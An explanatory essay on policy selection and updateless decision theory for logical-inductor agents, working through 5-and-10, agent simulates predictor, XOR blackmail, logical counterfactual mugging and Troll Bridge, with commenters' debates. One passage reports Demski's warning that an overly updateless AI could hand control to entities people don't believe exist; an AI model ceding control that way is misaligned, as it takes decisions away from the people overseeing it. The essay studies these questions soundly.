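4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

More time to think makes this worse, because a longer search is more likely to find the misleading proof. Small changes to the agent don't reliably help either. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds about its payoffs will take the $10 here, because the straightforward proof is very short. But making the surrounding world harder to predict lengthens that proof and hardly changes the length of the misleading one, so the agent finds the misleading one first.

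Policy selection avoids the trap by learning from experience. The agent may start out believing that taking the $10 is worth −$10, but exploration will sometimes make it take the $10, and it will see that it gets $10. As long as f keeps growing, the early market eventually learns from those rounds. The agent doesn't need to disregard any information here. An agent that acted directly on P_n would also learn to take the $10 if it explored the same way, so the problem tests the agent's beliefs about its options rather than its updatelessness.

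### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher noticed a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and the open box always holds $1,000. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box. Once it knows, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, whatever the closed box holds. The predictor can't fully simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument and conclude that the agent will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000, while an agent that couldn't run the simulation might have gotten $1,000,000.

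*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the predictor looks for proofs, up to a certain length, in the stronger axioms of set theory. The agent searches for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. If the closed box is full, the agent can prove this by simulating the predictor, so it proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 and takes both. If the closed box is empty, the first proof it finds is that taking both earns $1,000, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the closed box empty.

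The agent does better if we swap the two systems. It can then prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it can't prove that anything earns $1,001,000. It proves that taking one box earns $1,000,000, and it takes one. In the unfavourable version, the agent's axioms don't show that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably reasonable. The formal version still describes it as worrying that the agent proves that taking one box earns nothing and fails to prove that it earns a million.

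Demski restates the problem for logical inductors, where the difference in axioms matters less because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. The agent has time to compute P_n, but the predictor can compute only P_g(n), where g(n) is less than n. Policy selection succeeds if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), because the agent then adopts a policy before it knows the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out which policy that is. The early market's prices can reflect that a policy of taking one box tends to go with a full box.

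The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. Let q be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 × q, the agent expects 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars, or 1,000 + 999,000q, so it should always take only the closed box. If the predictor puts in the full million whenever q is at least 95%, the agent does slightly better by taking both boxes nearly 5% of the time, for an expected payoff of almost $1,000,050.

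A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent that looks for proofs can't easily use the same trick. It could stop after a short search and take one box, and the predictor could prove that it did. But to know when stopping early is a good idea, the agent must search long enough to prove that the predictor makes no errors, yet still stop early enough for the predictor to foresee its action. Results related to Löb's theorem make it very unlikely that any search length meets both conditions. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without a proof, so it may well have a suitable period in which to choose.

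Demski adds a case in which the reward is existence instead of a million dollars. A creator gives an agent an arbitrary goal, examines its program, and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers sets back the agent's goal, but the agent would rather plant them than never exist. Policy selection handles this in the same way if the agent chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. The inductor may infer the agent's existence too soon if it begins with axioms about the agent or with what the agent can see and hear. No choice of f will help if that information is there from the start.

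### XOR blackmail

LessWrong's *Termite dilemma* describes a letter to the owner of an apartment building from an honest sender who is an excellent predictor and wants money. The sender writes that either the owner will pay the sender $1,000 or the building already has a terrible termite infestation, but not both. The sender didn't cause any infestation, and dealing with one would cost $1,000,000. The problem gets its name from "XOR", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

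After reading the letter, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, the building has no termites, and if it refuses, the building has them. Losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000, so it pays. But the sender mails the letter only when the statement in it is true, so the agent's policy affects when the letter comes and has no effect on the termites:

| Policy | No termites | Termites |
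|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, agent loses nothing | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000,000 |

If t is the probability of termites, refusing costs 1,000,000t dollars on average and paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). When t is 1%, refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs $10,990. Refusing is the better policy for any t below 1.

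To set up the problem for policy selection, Demski adds the letter to the list of established statements that the inductor uses to form P_n. The predictor examines a simulated agent that has received the letter, whether or not it will send a real one. The agent must choose its policy before the letter reaches the inductor, so f(n) must be early enough that P_f(n) doesn't include the letter. The early market then has access to the whole table and learns that the policy doesn't affect the chance of termites, so the agent refuses to pay.

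Causal and functional agents refuse even after reading the letter, so an agent doesn't need to be updateless to get this right. Policy selection has to choose before the letter arrives because it uses conditional probabilities, as an evidential agent does, and would otherwise make the evidential agent's mistake. Demski thinks choosing early is a reasonable way to handle such cases. He doubts that there is a single correct theory of what would happen if an agent acted differently. As a workable substitute, an agent can go back to an earlier state of belief, in which its action is still uncertain, and use ordinary conditional probabilities there. Different starting points give different answers, though, and none is uniquely correct.

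### The logical coin

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, let q be the early market's probability that the agent is on the losing side, where Omega asks it for $100. As we saw, paying is the better policy if the chance of winning, 1 − q, is above 1/101. So once the early market has learned that Omega rewards agents with a policy of paying, the agent adopts that policy whenever q is less than 100/101, or about 99%. By day n, the agent may have computed the digit and be certain that it has lost, but the policy still returns "pay".

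More generally, if the agent pays C when it loses and receives R when it wins, the policy of paying is worth R(1 − q) − Cq, so the agent adopts it when q is less than R/(R + C). With a prize of $1,000, the threshold falls to 10/11, or about 91%. With a prize of $101, it is just over one half, so even weak evidence that the agent will lose would make it refuse.

So f must grow slowly enough that the early market can't become too confident about the digit. Demski's condition is that the coin must be too hard for the market to compute by day f(n). An easier coin that fails this condition will meet it if f grows more slowly, but the agent will then take longer to settle on reasonable policies.

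Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the start and, when it found one, commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging or work out what to do about it. He also doubted that information divides neatly into the kind an agent should ignore and the kind it should use. Choosing a policy covers both kinds, because the agent decides how to respond to each piece of information.

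### Who gains from the policy?

Policy selection can handle both agent simulates predictor and the logical coin, but Demski argues in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that they call for different kinds of updateless reasoning. He calls the first kind "all-upside" because the agent that makes the decision itself gets the million if it decides as its earlier self would have wanted. He calls the kind in counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside" because the agent that pays Omega loses $100, while the benefit goes to another possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the prior.

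The policy of paying Omega is worthwhile only if q is below 100/101, so an agent whose prior gives a higher q could reasonably refuse. By contrast, when the predictor knows the agent's policy, taking one box earns more than taking both, and the agent doesn't have to weigh one possible self's interests against another's. Refusing to pay in XOR blackmail is similar, since it is the better policy for every t below 1.

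A commenter objected that in both cases the gain goes to a different possible self. On this view, an agent that has simulated the predictor and found the box empty makes its own situation impossible by taking one box, while an agent that pays Omega still exists and is $100 poorer. Demski agreed but thought the distinction survived if described in terms of commitments. Committing to take one box rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, whereas committing to pay Omega is a gamble. The difference matters more when the uncertainty is mathematical, because the right prior is unclear and a policy that is good whatever the probabilities doesn't need one.

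A decision theory can get the all-upside cases right without the others. Demski mentions asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal in which the agent uses its best current estimate of what it will receive. That agent treats the digit of pi as settled and refuses to pay Omega. He thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would get only the other cases right. Policy selection handles both kinds, though only as far as f allows. Demski suggests that separate methods might work better, with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and some weaker guarantee for the rest. He later commented that he still used the distinction but had not had much success solving either part on its own.

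### Can the agent tell that the coin is hard?

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tested the logical coin with an agent that searches for proofs. The agent can find short proofs. The predictor can find medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Determining whether the coin is true takes a long proof. If the coin is true, the agent chooses whether to pay $100. If the coin is false, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it can find a medium-length proof that if the coin is true, the agent pays.

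For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would receive if the coin were true and if it were false. It adds the two amounts and picks the action with the highest total it has found. For paying, it finds a total of $9,900. To find a higher total for refusing, it would have to prove that the predictor rewards it anyway. But if the agent refuses, there is a medium-length proof that it refuses. Combined with a proof that it pays if the coin is true, this would give a medium-length proof that the coin is false, and by assumption there isn't one. So the agent pays.

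The commenter didn't consider this a real success, since the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Although we know that the coin is hard, the agent can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin is false. If there were one, "If the coin is true, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, because its first part would be provably false, and the predictor would also reward agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that its axioms lead to no contradiction within medium-length proofs, which it can't do using only short ones. The commenter expected a logical inductor to have the same trouble, since it too would need to know that no easy argument settles the coin.

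Demski didn't see why it would. An inductor doesn't need a proof that the coin is hard. It can estimate the difficulty from experience with similar problems, or from cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are hard. If it has no such evidence, the coin might be easy, and the agent is right to take that possibility into account.

To include this in the earlier calculation, let e be the early market's probability that, if the coin is false, the predictor can prove it and so rewards everyone. Refusing is then worth 10,000(1 − q)e dollars, and paying is better when 10,000(1 − q)(1 − e) is greater than 100q. With q at one half, the agent pays as long as e is below 99%, so it can choose correctly even when it is quite unsure whether the coin is hard.

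The commenter accepted that Demski might be right and said that, if so, an agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program that the inductor rated highly, and then run it. The successor would compute the digit when betting on it and would pay when Omega asked. Demski answered that a program chosen so early could be terrible, because the inductor's early beliefs may be quite bad. He added that there ought to be something to say about how to balance this risk against the danger of running the inductor for too long.

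## How long should the agent think before it fixes a policy?

If an agent that uses policy selection ends its early run too late, the early market has already computed a fact that the agent would do better to ignore. If it ends the run too soon, the market's prices are still close to arbitrary, and so is the policy that scores highest. *Predictable Exploration* gave no guarantee that the first inductor would have run for long enough. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski asks whether there is a principled way to avoid both dangers. He doesn't expect one, but he does expect that something formal can be said about the best place to stop.

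### Coins that are too easy

Demski's agent reliably pays Omega only if the early market, run to day f(n), can't compute the digit that serves as the coin. Suppose the theorem prover settles that digit on day 20. With f(n) = log₂ n, the early market reaches day 20 at problem 1,048,576. From then on, the market has the digit before the agent chooses a policy, and an agent on the losing side refuses to pay.

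A slower f postpones this. With f(n) = log₂(log₂ n), the early run doesn't reach day 20 until the problem's number has more than 315,000 digits. But on every problem before that, the agent chooses its policy with a market less than 20 days old. Demski considers this a trade-off. An agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously, because a market too young to have computed an easy digit won't have worked out much else either. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he says we want the agent to be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that it does something random.

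No choice of f works for every coin. The function must keep growing so that the early market can learn, so a coin of any fixed difficulty eventually becomes too easy. The agent can keep paying only if the coins get harder as n increases.

A stopping time is also a crude way to select information, since it removes everything the inductor would have learned later, whether useful or harmful. If the inductor needs 50 days to learn how Omega's game works and only 20 to compute the digit, no stopping time lets it learn the game without also computing the digit.

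### The agent that plants flowers

Any stopping time may be too late for the flower-planting agent. Its creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers, whatever its own goal is. Suppose the agent values existing at 10, planting flowers at −1, and never existing at 0. A policy of planting gets it 9, while a policy of refusing gets it 0 because the creator never runs it. But if the agent takes its existence for granted when it chooses, it compares 9 for planting with 10 for refusing, and it refuses. The creator can see this in the program and doesn't run it.

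Policy selection can avoid this if the utility function also covers the worlds where the creator rejects the program, because early market prices can then leave it uncertain whether the agent exists. But axioms about the agent, or data from its senses, may settle the question at the start, without even the period of uncertainty that exists while an easy digit is being computed.

The designer could try to withhold this information until the agent has chosen its policy, as Demski does with the letter in XOR blackmail. The early market would still need a description of the program to predict what the creator will find in it, but the description needn't imply that anybody runs the program. This could work for sense data, but the designer would have to know beforehand which facts to withhold, and f was supposed to make that unnecessary.

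### Is a large number prime?

In the examples so far, less thinking makes the agent more willing to pay, but Demski mentions a case that works differently. Suppose Omega uses the primality of some large, random-looking number as its coin. Many quick tests give evidence about whether a number is prime, and he asks how many the agent should use before it decides whether to take the gamble.

Demski gives no figures, so the ones here are added for illustration. Someone picks a 100-digit number at random. If it is composite (not prime), Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the number been composite. *Primality Testing* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026) gives the chance that a random whole number below a large n is prime as roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of n. For 100 digits, this is about 1/230, or 0.43%.

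The payoffs are the usual ones, so paying is again the better policy only when p, the chance that the number is prime, is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. Ruling out small factors raises p. Half of all 100-digit numbers are even, and none of those are prime, so learning that the number is odd doubles p. Learning that it isn't divisible by 3 multiplies p by another 3/2.

| What the agent has worked out | Chance of a prime | Value of paying | Better policy |
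|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this number | 0.43% | −$56 | Refuse |
| 2 is not a factor | 0.87% | −$12 | Refuse |
| Neither 2 nor 3 is a factor | 1.30% | +$32 | Pay |
| None of 2, 3, 5 and 7 is a factor | 1.90% | +$92 | Pay |
| The number is composite | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent that chose its policy before doing any tests would refuse to pay. If it first did a few seconds of arithmetic, it would pay. If it went on to prove the number composite and then used its new beliefs to decide, it would refuse again. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute a logical coin, as the kind that should agree to pay. In this game, however, an agent that can't check for small factors should refuse.

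Telling the agent to use the most ignorant state available doesn't settle how long it should think. The estimate of 0.43% already depends on a mathematical result about how common primes are. An agent without this result might give the number an even chance of being prime and pay at once. Demski sees no apparent line between being too updateless and not being updateless enough, and it is defensible to stop thinking at any row of the table.

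### Asking a still earlier market

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage. The agent would run the inductor to day f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n), which would then determine how it uses P_n. If the inductor had learned something harmful by day f(n), the agent could already have decided, using the beliefs of day f(f(n)), to ignore it.

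Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Demski, replied that extra stages help in particular cases but don't change the underlying trade-off. They give the agent more protection against harmful knowledge, but the earliest market also makes less sensible decisions. With f(n) = log₂ n and a full run of a billion days, the middle market is 30 days old and the earliest is about five. Since a policy can be any program, an agent that chose its policy once, at day f(f(n)), could already choose a program that ran the inductor to day f(n) and consulted it. Ngo's proposal is therefore close to ordinary policy selection with a slower f.

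Soto thinks the problem has no general solution. An agent that fixes its policy while its market is still chaotic has updated on too little, but if it thinks for longer, it may learn things it should have ignored. To avoid both problems, it would have to know already which information to use. It could work this out by thinking at length, but then it would already have updated, or it could start with the right prior by luck.

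Demski replied to Ngo that we should look for a way to respect human intuitions about which things to be updateless about. He warned that an AI that is too updateless could hand over control to entities we don't think exist, because it still gives weight to the possibilities in which they do. He also warned that an AI that updates too much could miss the chance to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a multiverse. Soto agrees that we have to study the human prior and the situations we face, instead of looking for a result that holds everywhere. But this replaces the question of how to choose f with the question of which human intuitions to trust, and people disagree about whether to pay on a logical coin.

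### An adviser that learns slowly

Soto believes that real agents use what he calls "slow-learning policy selection". A small reasoner with little computing time recommends policies to a large one, and learns much more slowly than the large one does. If the small reasoner recommends paying Omega, the large reasoner will pay for a long time, even after it has worked out the coin's outcome for itself. The small reasoner may eventually recommend something else.

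Demski's algorithm already has this feature, since the early market gets older as f(n) grows. The effect is clearest when Omega uses the same digit of pi every week. If the digit is even, an agent permanently committed to paying will pay $100 a week forever, while an agent with a slow-learning adviser will pay only until the adviser has computed the digit. Many people would find it sensible to stop then, but the agent's first self, which didn't know the digit, would have wanted it to continue. Omega can also predict when the adviser will compute the digit. If the digit is odd, Omega has no reason to pay the agent for the weeks after that date, because the agent would no longer be paying if the digit had been even.

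Slow learning limits how long the agent follows a policy that it would reject given its later beliefs, but the agent loses some of the benefit. Soto thinks any problem that slow learning doesn't solve is unsolvable in principle, because no agent can both fully use and fully ignore the same information.

One reply is that the small reasoner has a different purpose, which is to let weaker agents follow a powerful agent's reasoning and respond to it. On this view, the order of the steps is what matters. In agent simulates predictor, the agent can know what the predictor has done, as long as it chooses its policy without using that knowledge. It can apply the policy to the knowledge immediately afterwards. This is a good account of agent simulates predictor, where the predictor's power determines how simple the agent's reasoning has to be. It is less helpful for a logical coin, where the agent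 also needs a probability for the coin, which the order of the steps doesn't determine.

### Thinking for as long as possible

More drastically, the agent could use every calculation it can make and be updateless only about what it observes. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Soto, prefers this because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The agent will lose money to Omega when the coin is logical, but the commenter doesn't expect such games to be common. An agent that expected one could bind itself, for instance by building another agent to play in its place.

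Soto answered that the agent would have to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might choose a bad commitment. The original difficulty then arises again when the agent decides which information to use. If its method for deciding depends on all its information, it has already updated. If the method doesn't depend on that information, the agent is simply updateless. The commenter accepted that the proposal gives up some value and didn't claim it solved the problem.

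Yudkowsky objected to a different part of the post, which portrayed updateless agents as afraid of information. He said that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn. But the earlier self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which discoveries, and Soto sees no rule for this that works for every prior. For an agent with limited computing power, ignorance does matter when it chooses its policy, because it can only use the beliefs it has then.

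### Starting from the predictor's ignorance

Perhaps the odds should come from Omega's situation instead of the agent's. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* has an example where this would matter. Omega computes the first digit of a tower of five 2s, which is 2 raised to the power 65,536. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on an even digit. The agent knows the number starts with 2, so it has to imagine not knowing this and ask how likely an even digit would then be.

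The post bases its answer on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. Small digits come first more often than large ones, and even digits come first in 39.11% of cases. With these probabilities, paying is worth about $1.57 on average. If the agent instead imagined knowing nothing about first digits and gave odd and even equal chances, paying would lose 50 cents on average.

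A commenter there suggests replacing the question about mathematics with the question of what Omega might have used to decide whether to ask for money. If Omega always uses towers of exponents, Benford's law applies. If it might have used a digit of pi, the agent should give some weight to the odds having been even. With these payoffs, the agent should refuse once it thinks there is more than about a 76% chance that Omega used a digit of pi.

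A similar proposal led to a long exchange in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Omega offers $100 if the second prime number is 4, but only to an agent that would pay $1 otherwise. The commenter who raised this case argued that the agent should model how Omega came to choose the statement, rather than try to recover an artificial state in which it didn't know that the second prime is 3. The commenter was unsure how much knowledge the agent would have to set aside to do this. It must at least forget that Omega was going to ask this exact question, and it might have to go back much further.

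Demski objected that an agent's reason for using its own prior doesn't apply to Omega's beliefs. An agent that chooses a policy by its own prior already behaves as it would want to, so it doesn't want to change its decision theory. An agent that used Omega's beliefs would accept bad deals. It might give up $10 in the real world for $1 million in a world it had always considered incredibly unlikely, only because Omega had considered that world likely. If the agent gives that world a one-in-a-million chance, the prize adds only $1 to the policy's expected value.

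He then partly changed his mind. Omega might predict the agent by imagining a version of it that thinks the unlikely world is likely. The real agent would want that version to pay, and the two might reach something like mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, each paying for the other's benefit. Demski wasn't sure that such a game was fair, since no agent can do well in general if Omega may edit its mind at will. He proposed that an agent is inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation.

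The commenter also backed down, concluding that the agent probably shouldn't pay over "the second prime is 4" unless Omega edits its mind drastically. But they still thought it mattered how Omega chooses statements. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods, the agent shouldn't pay even when it can't tell that they are false. Demski added that if Omega is equally likely to pick truths and falsehoods, paying on an obvious absurdity could be part of a policy that does well on average. The early market should therefore reflect how Omega picks its questions, along with any other evidence about the game. This gives the agent better probabilities, but it doesn't determine how long the early market should run.

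### Doubts about universal inductors

A 2018 argument about universal inductors, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether an agent should want to be fully updateless about mathematics. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that has no theorem prover feeding it proven statements and whose prices obey the laws of probability at every stage. It can still learn a theory by conditioning on the theory's theorems, and its conditional probabilities then behave like those of an ordinary logical inductor. Because its later beliefs come from conditioning its earlier ones, it looks more like the prior that UDT needs.

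The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the beliefs that a universal inductor approaches after unlimited running, and condition them on the opening binary digits of a constant such as pi.
2. Let Omega choose a much later digit. If it is 1, Omega pays $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. If it is 0, Omega asks for $1.
3. The inductor gives the full sequence of pi's digits a positive probability, because a short program can produce it. As *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains, a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it is more complicated, so it gets less. After enough opening digits, the inductor is almost certain of the later one.
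4. If the later digit is 1, the agent values the policy of paying at nearly $2, since it hardly expects to have to pay, and it adopts the policy. If the digit is 0, it values paying at nearly −$1 and refuses.

The earlier post attributed its proposal's failure to the inductor's knowledge of pi, but here that knowledge looks like an advantage. The agent collects whenever the digit is 1 and never pays when it is 0. If the two digits are equally common, it earns $1 per game on average, while an agent that always pays earns 50 cents.

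The obvious objection is that Omega won't be fooled. When the digit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if it were 0, and the agent would then calculate a 0 and refuse. According to the argument, though, nobody can change an inductor's calculations so neatly. Some of its traders compute the digit by familiar methods, and others use encrypted programs, random sampling or methods that nobody has invented yet. To make them all agree on the wrong digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

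Suppose that Omega changes only the calculations it can easily find. One inductor relies on traders whose methods Omega doesn't recognise. This inductor still believes that the digit is 1 when Omega supposes it is 0, so Omega predicts that it will pay and rewards it. Another inductor relies on traders that Omega does alter. It comes to believe that the digit is 0, so Omega predicts that it will refuse and gives it nothing. Both would act the same way in reality, and Omega treats them differently only because of how they calculate. According to the 2018 argument, such a game is unfair, like judging people by what they would do if they believed the moon was about to hit the earth.

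### What does Omega hold fixed?

The same argument gives a rule for how much to learn before choosing a policy. Suppose Omega's coin is a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, with the same payoffs of $2 and −$1. The agent may first look at an auxiliary bit that matches the coin 75% of the time. Paying regardless is worth 50 cents. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1), or 62.5 cents, so the agent gains by looking.

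But this assumes that Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it supposes its coin came up 0. If Omega also supposes that the auxiliary bit was 0, it predicts that an agent with the selective policy will refuse. That agent sometimes pays but never collects, so it loses 12.5 cents on average and should have chosen its policy without looking.

More generally, let x be the information that Omega holds fixed in its suppositions, and let π be a policy for responding to everything else. If R is the agent's reward, then

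Σ_x P(x) × max_π E(R | x, π) ≥ max_π Σ_x P(x) × E(R | x, π)

An agent that picks one policy for every x can't do better than an agent that learns x and then picks the best policy. The agent should therefore learn everything that Omega will hold fixed, then select a policy for the rest. On this view, updatelessness about mathematics has more to do with influencing a predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

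Under this rule, an agent facing the 100-digit number should check for small factors if Omega supposes the number composite without changing which small factors it has. Before any tests, the policy "pay unless 2 or 3 is a factor" has an expected value of about $10.50, compared with $0 for refusing and -$56 for always paying. Checking 5 and 7 as well raises the value to about $21. The early market doesn't have to run these tests itself, because a policy can include them. But the agent can't keep adding tests indefinitely. A number that passes every test for factors is prime, so at some point Omega can't suppose it composite without changing a test result. Nobody has said in general where that point is, so the rule replaces the question of how long the agent should think with the question of what Omega's supposition leaves unchanged.

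The 2018 argument also drew two objections. One is that Omega's game is meant to use a digit the agent can't work out in advance, but the argument assumes beliefs that an inductor approaches only as its running time grows without limit. An agent with a realistic amount of time may have no idea what the digit is.

The other objection doesn't require impossible suppositions. At the start, nobody, including Omega, has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of a certain digit of pi. Omega estimates s, the probability that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability s. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. An agent that Omega expects to pay earns about $4.50 on average, and one that it expects to refuse earns nothing.

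Omega makes its estimate here while the digit is unknown, so it never has to imagine a false digit, and paying is the better policy for ordinary reasons. For policy selection, this version limits how late the early run can end, because the agent has to choose before its market can compute the digit. It doesn't limit how early the run can end, and the run may end before the market can model the game.

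## Why does policy selection fail the Troll Bridge problem?

A slower f lets policy selection handle easier logical coins, but no f is slow enough for the Troll Bridge problem. The agent fails because of a proof about its own behaviour. If Demski's argument is right, the early market eventually finds that proof however slowly f grows.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses as an act of exploration, on one of the rare occasions when it adopts a policy at random. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski gives these payoffs:

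| What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stays on its own side | 5 |
| Crosses because crossing is its highest-scoring policy | 10 |
| Crosses while exploring | 0 |

The agent should cross. If it crosses because it expects crossing to be best, the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.

### Pessimism that confirms itself

Because policy scores are conditional expectations, the score for crossing depends on the agent's likely reason for crossing. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of crossing while exploring and a probability c of crossing by choice. Its expected payoff given that it crosses is 10c/(c + 0.01), which is more than 5 if c is above 1%. An agent that is almost sure it will cross by choice therefore values crossing at about 9.9 and crosses, while one that is sure it won't cross by choice values crossing at 0 and stays.

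Exploration corrects the agent's mistake in the 5-and-10 problem but reinforces it in Troll Bridge. An agent that starts out pessimistic crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge every time.

Whether the agent refuses to cross at first depends on its initial beliefs, but Demski argues that even an optimistic agent will end up refusing.

### Löb's theorem

His argument relies on Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. By this theorem, if a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. So a system can prove the "if" sentence only for statements it can prove anyway, although we might expect a sensible system to prove it for every S, since it only means that a proof of S can be relied on.

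The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false". The enlarged system can now prove that the original system doesn't prove S.
3. This amounts to proving that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
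4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to the original system therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that the original system already proves S.

### Why the agent stops crossing

Let S be the statement "If the agent crosses on problem n, it gets 0." Demski's argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the theorem prover has found a proof of S by day f(n).
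2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or crossing is its highest-scoring policy.
3. If n is large enough, the early market's prices reflect the proof. The market values crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, so crossing can't be the highest-scoring policy.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
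6. The agent's own axioms are enough to establish this. By Löb's theorem, they also prove S, with no supposition left over.
7. Once the early market has the proof, the agent stays on its own side except when it explores.

S is true only because the agent no longer crosses by choice once it has accepted the proof, so the argument doesn't show that the bridge is dangerous for an agent that does cross by choice.

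Demski called this a proof sketch and said he had not checked it in detail, but he was "fairly sure" that policy selection fails the problem. He credited the ideas mainly to Sam Eisenstat. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth really wanted to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as the theorem prover lists a statement, that trader immediately loses all its wealth. He expected the same result if prices moved to 100% quickly rather than instantly, but he could see how the difference might block the proof.

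Another difficulty is that the sketch concerns proofs found by a certain day, while Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length. A commenter on *Troll Bridge*, Demski's fuller 2019 treatment, pointed out that an agent might choose to cross because it hadn't yet found the proof. Demski answered that a version of the theorem exists for limited proof searches. That version needs extra assumptions because a limited search isn't generally guaranteed to find the right proof.

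### Why a slower f doesn't help

Suppose the theorem prover lists the proof on day 500. With f(n) = log₂ n, the early market reaches day 500 only at problem 2⁵⁰⁰, a 151-digit number. Until then, an optimistic agent can cross and collect 10 each time. A slower-growing f prolongs this run, but the run still ends when the early market reaches the proof. If f stopped growing before day 500, the agent would never see the proof, but its early market would also stop improving.

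Logical coins can get harder to reason about as n increases, but the troll's bridge doesn't, and one argument covers every sufficiently large n.

The two failures also have different causes. An agent that computes a digit of pi too soon has learned something true and useful, which it should ignore only when Omega asks for money. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent has a mistaken view of an option it isn't going to take. It wants to know what would happen if it decided to cross, but its conditional probabilities describe what happens when it crosses, which by then it does only when exploring. Choosing a policy earlier doesn't help if the agent still evaluates policies this way.

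### Must the agent be certain of disaster?

*Troll Bridge* also applies the argument to agents that don't use policy selection. In the purely logical version, the agent tries to prove what each action would earn and takes the one with the highest payoff it can prove. Staying earns 0, and crossing earns 10 unless the agent's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent proves that crossing would earn −10, so it stays.

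Demski can accept the agent's decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but he objects to its reasoning. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Stuart Armstrong found a possible gap in this version. It applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The seven steps above avoid this by first supposing that the bad result is provable and only then that the agent crosses. Armstrong also noted that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default.

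The mistake is clearer in a version with probabilities. The agent gives probability zero to anything its axioms refute, and it follows the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action it is certain it won't take. Otherwise it maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, which never happens if the axioms are consistent.

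This agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion, because the same argument makes it certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities avoid another obstacle based on Löb's theorem, which affects agents that must prove their actions good. But the Troll Bridge argument does seem to affect agents that reason with probabilities.

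Demski also considers a logical inductor that explores and acts directly on its latest beliefs. He claims it might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each round, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He doesn't give the proof for this case, which is the closest to policy selection.

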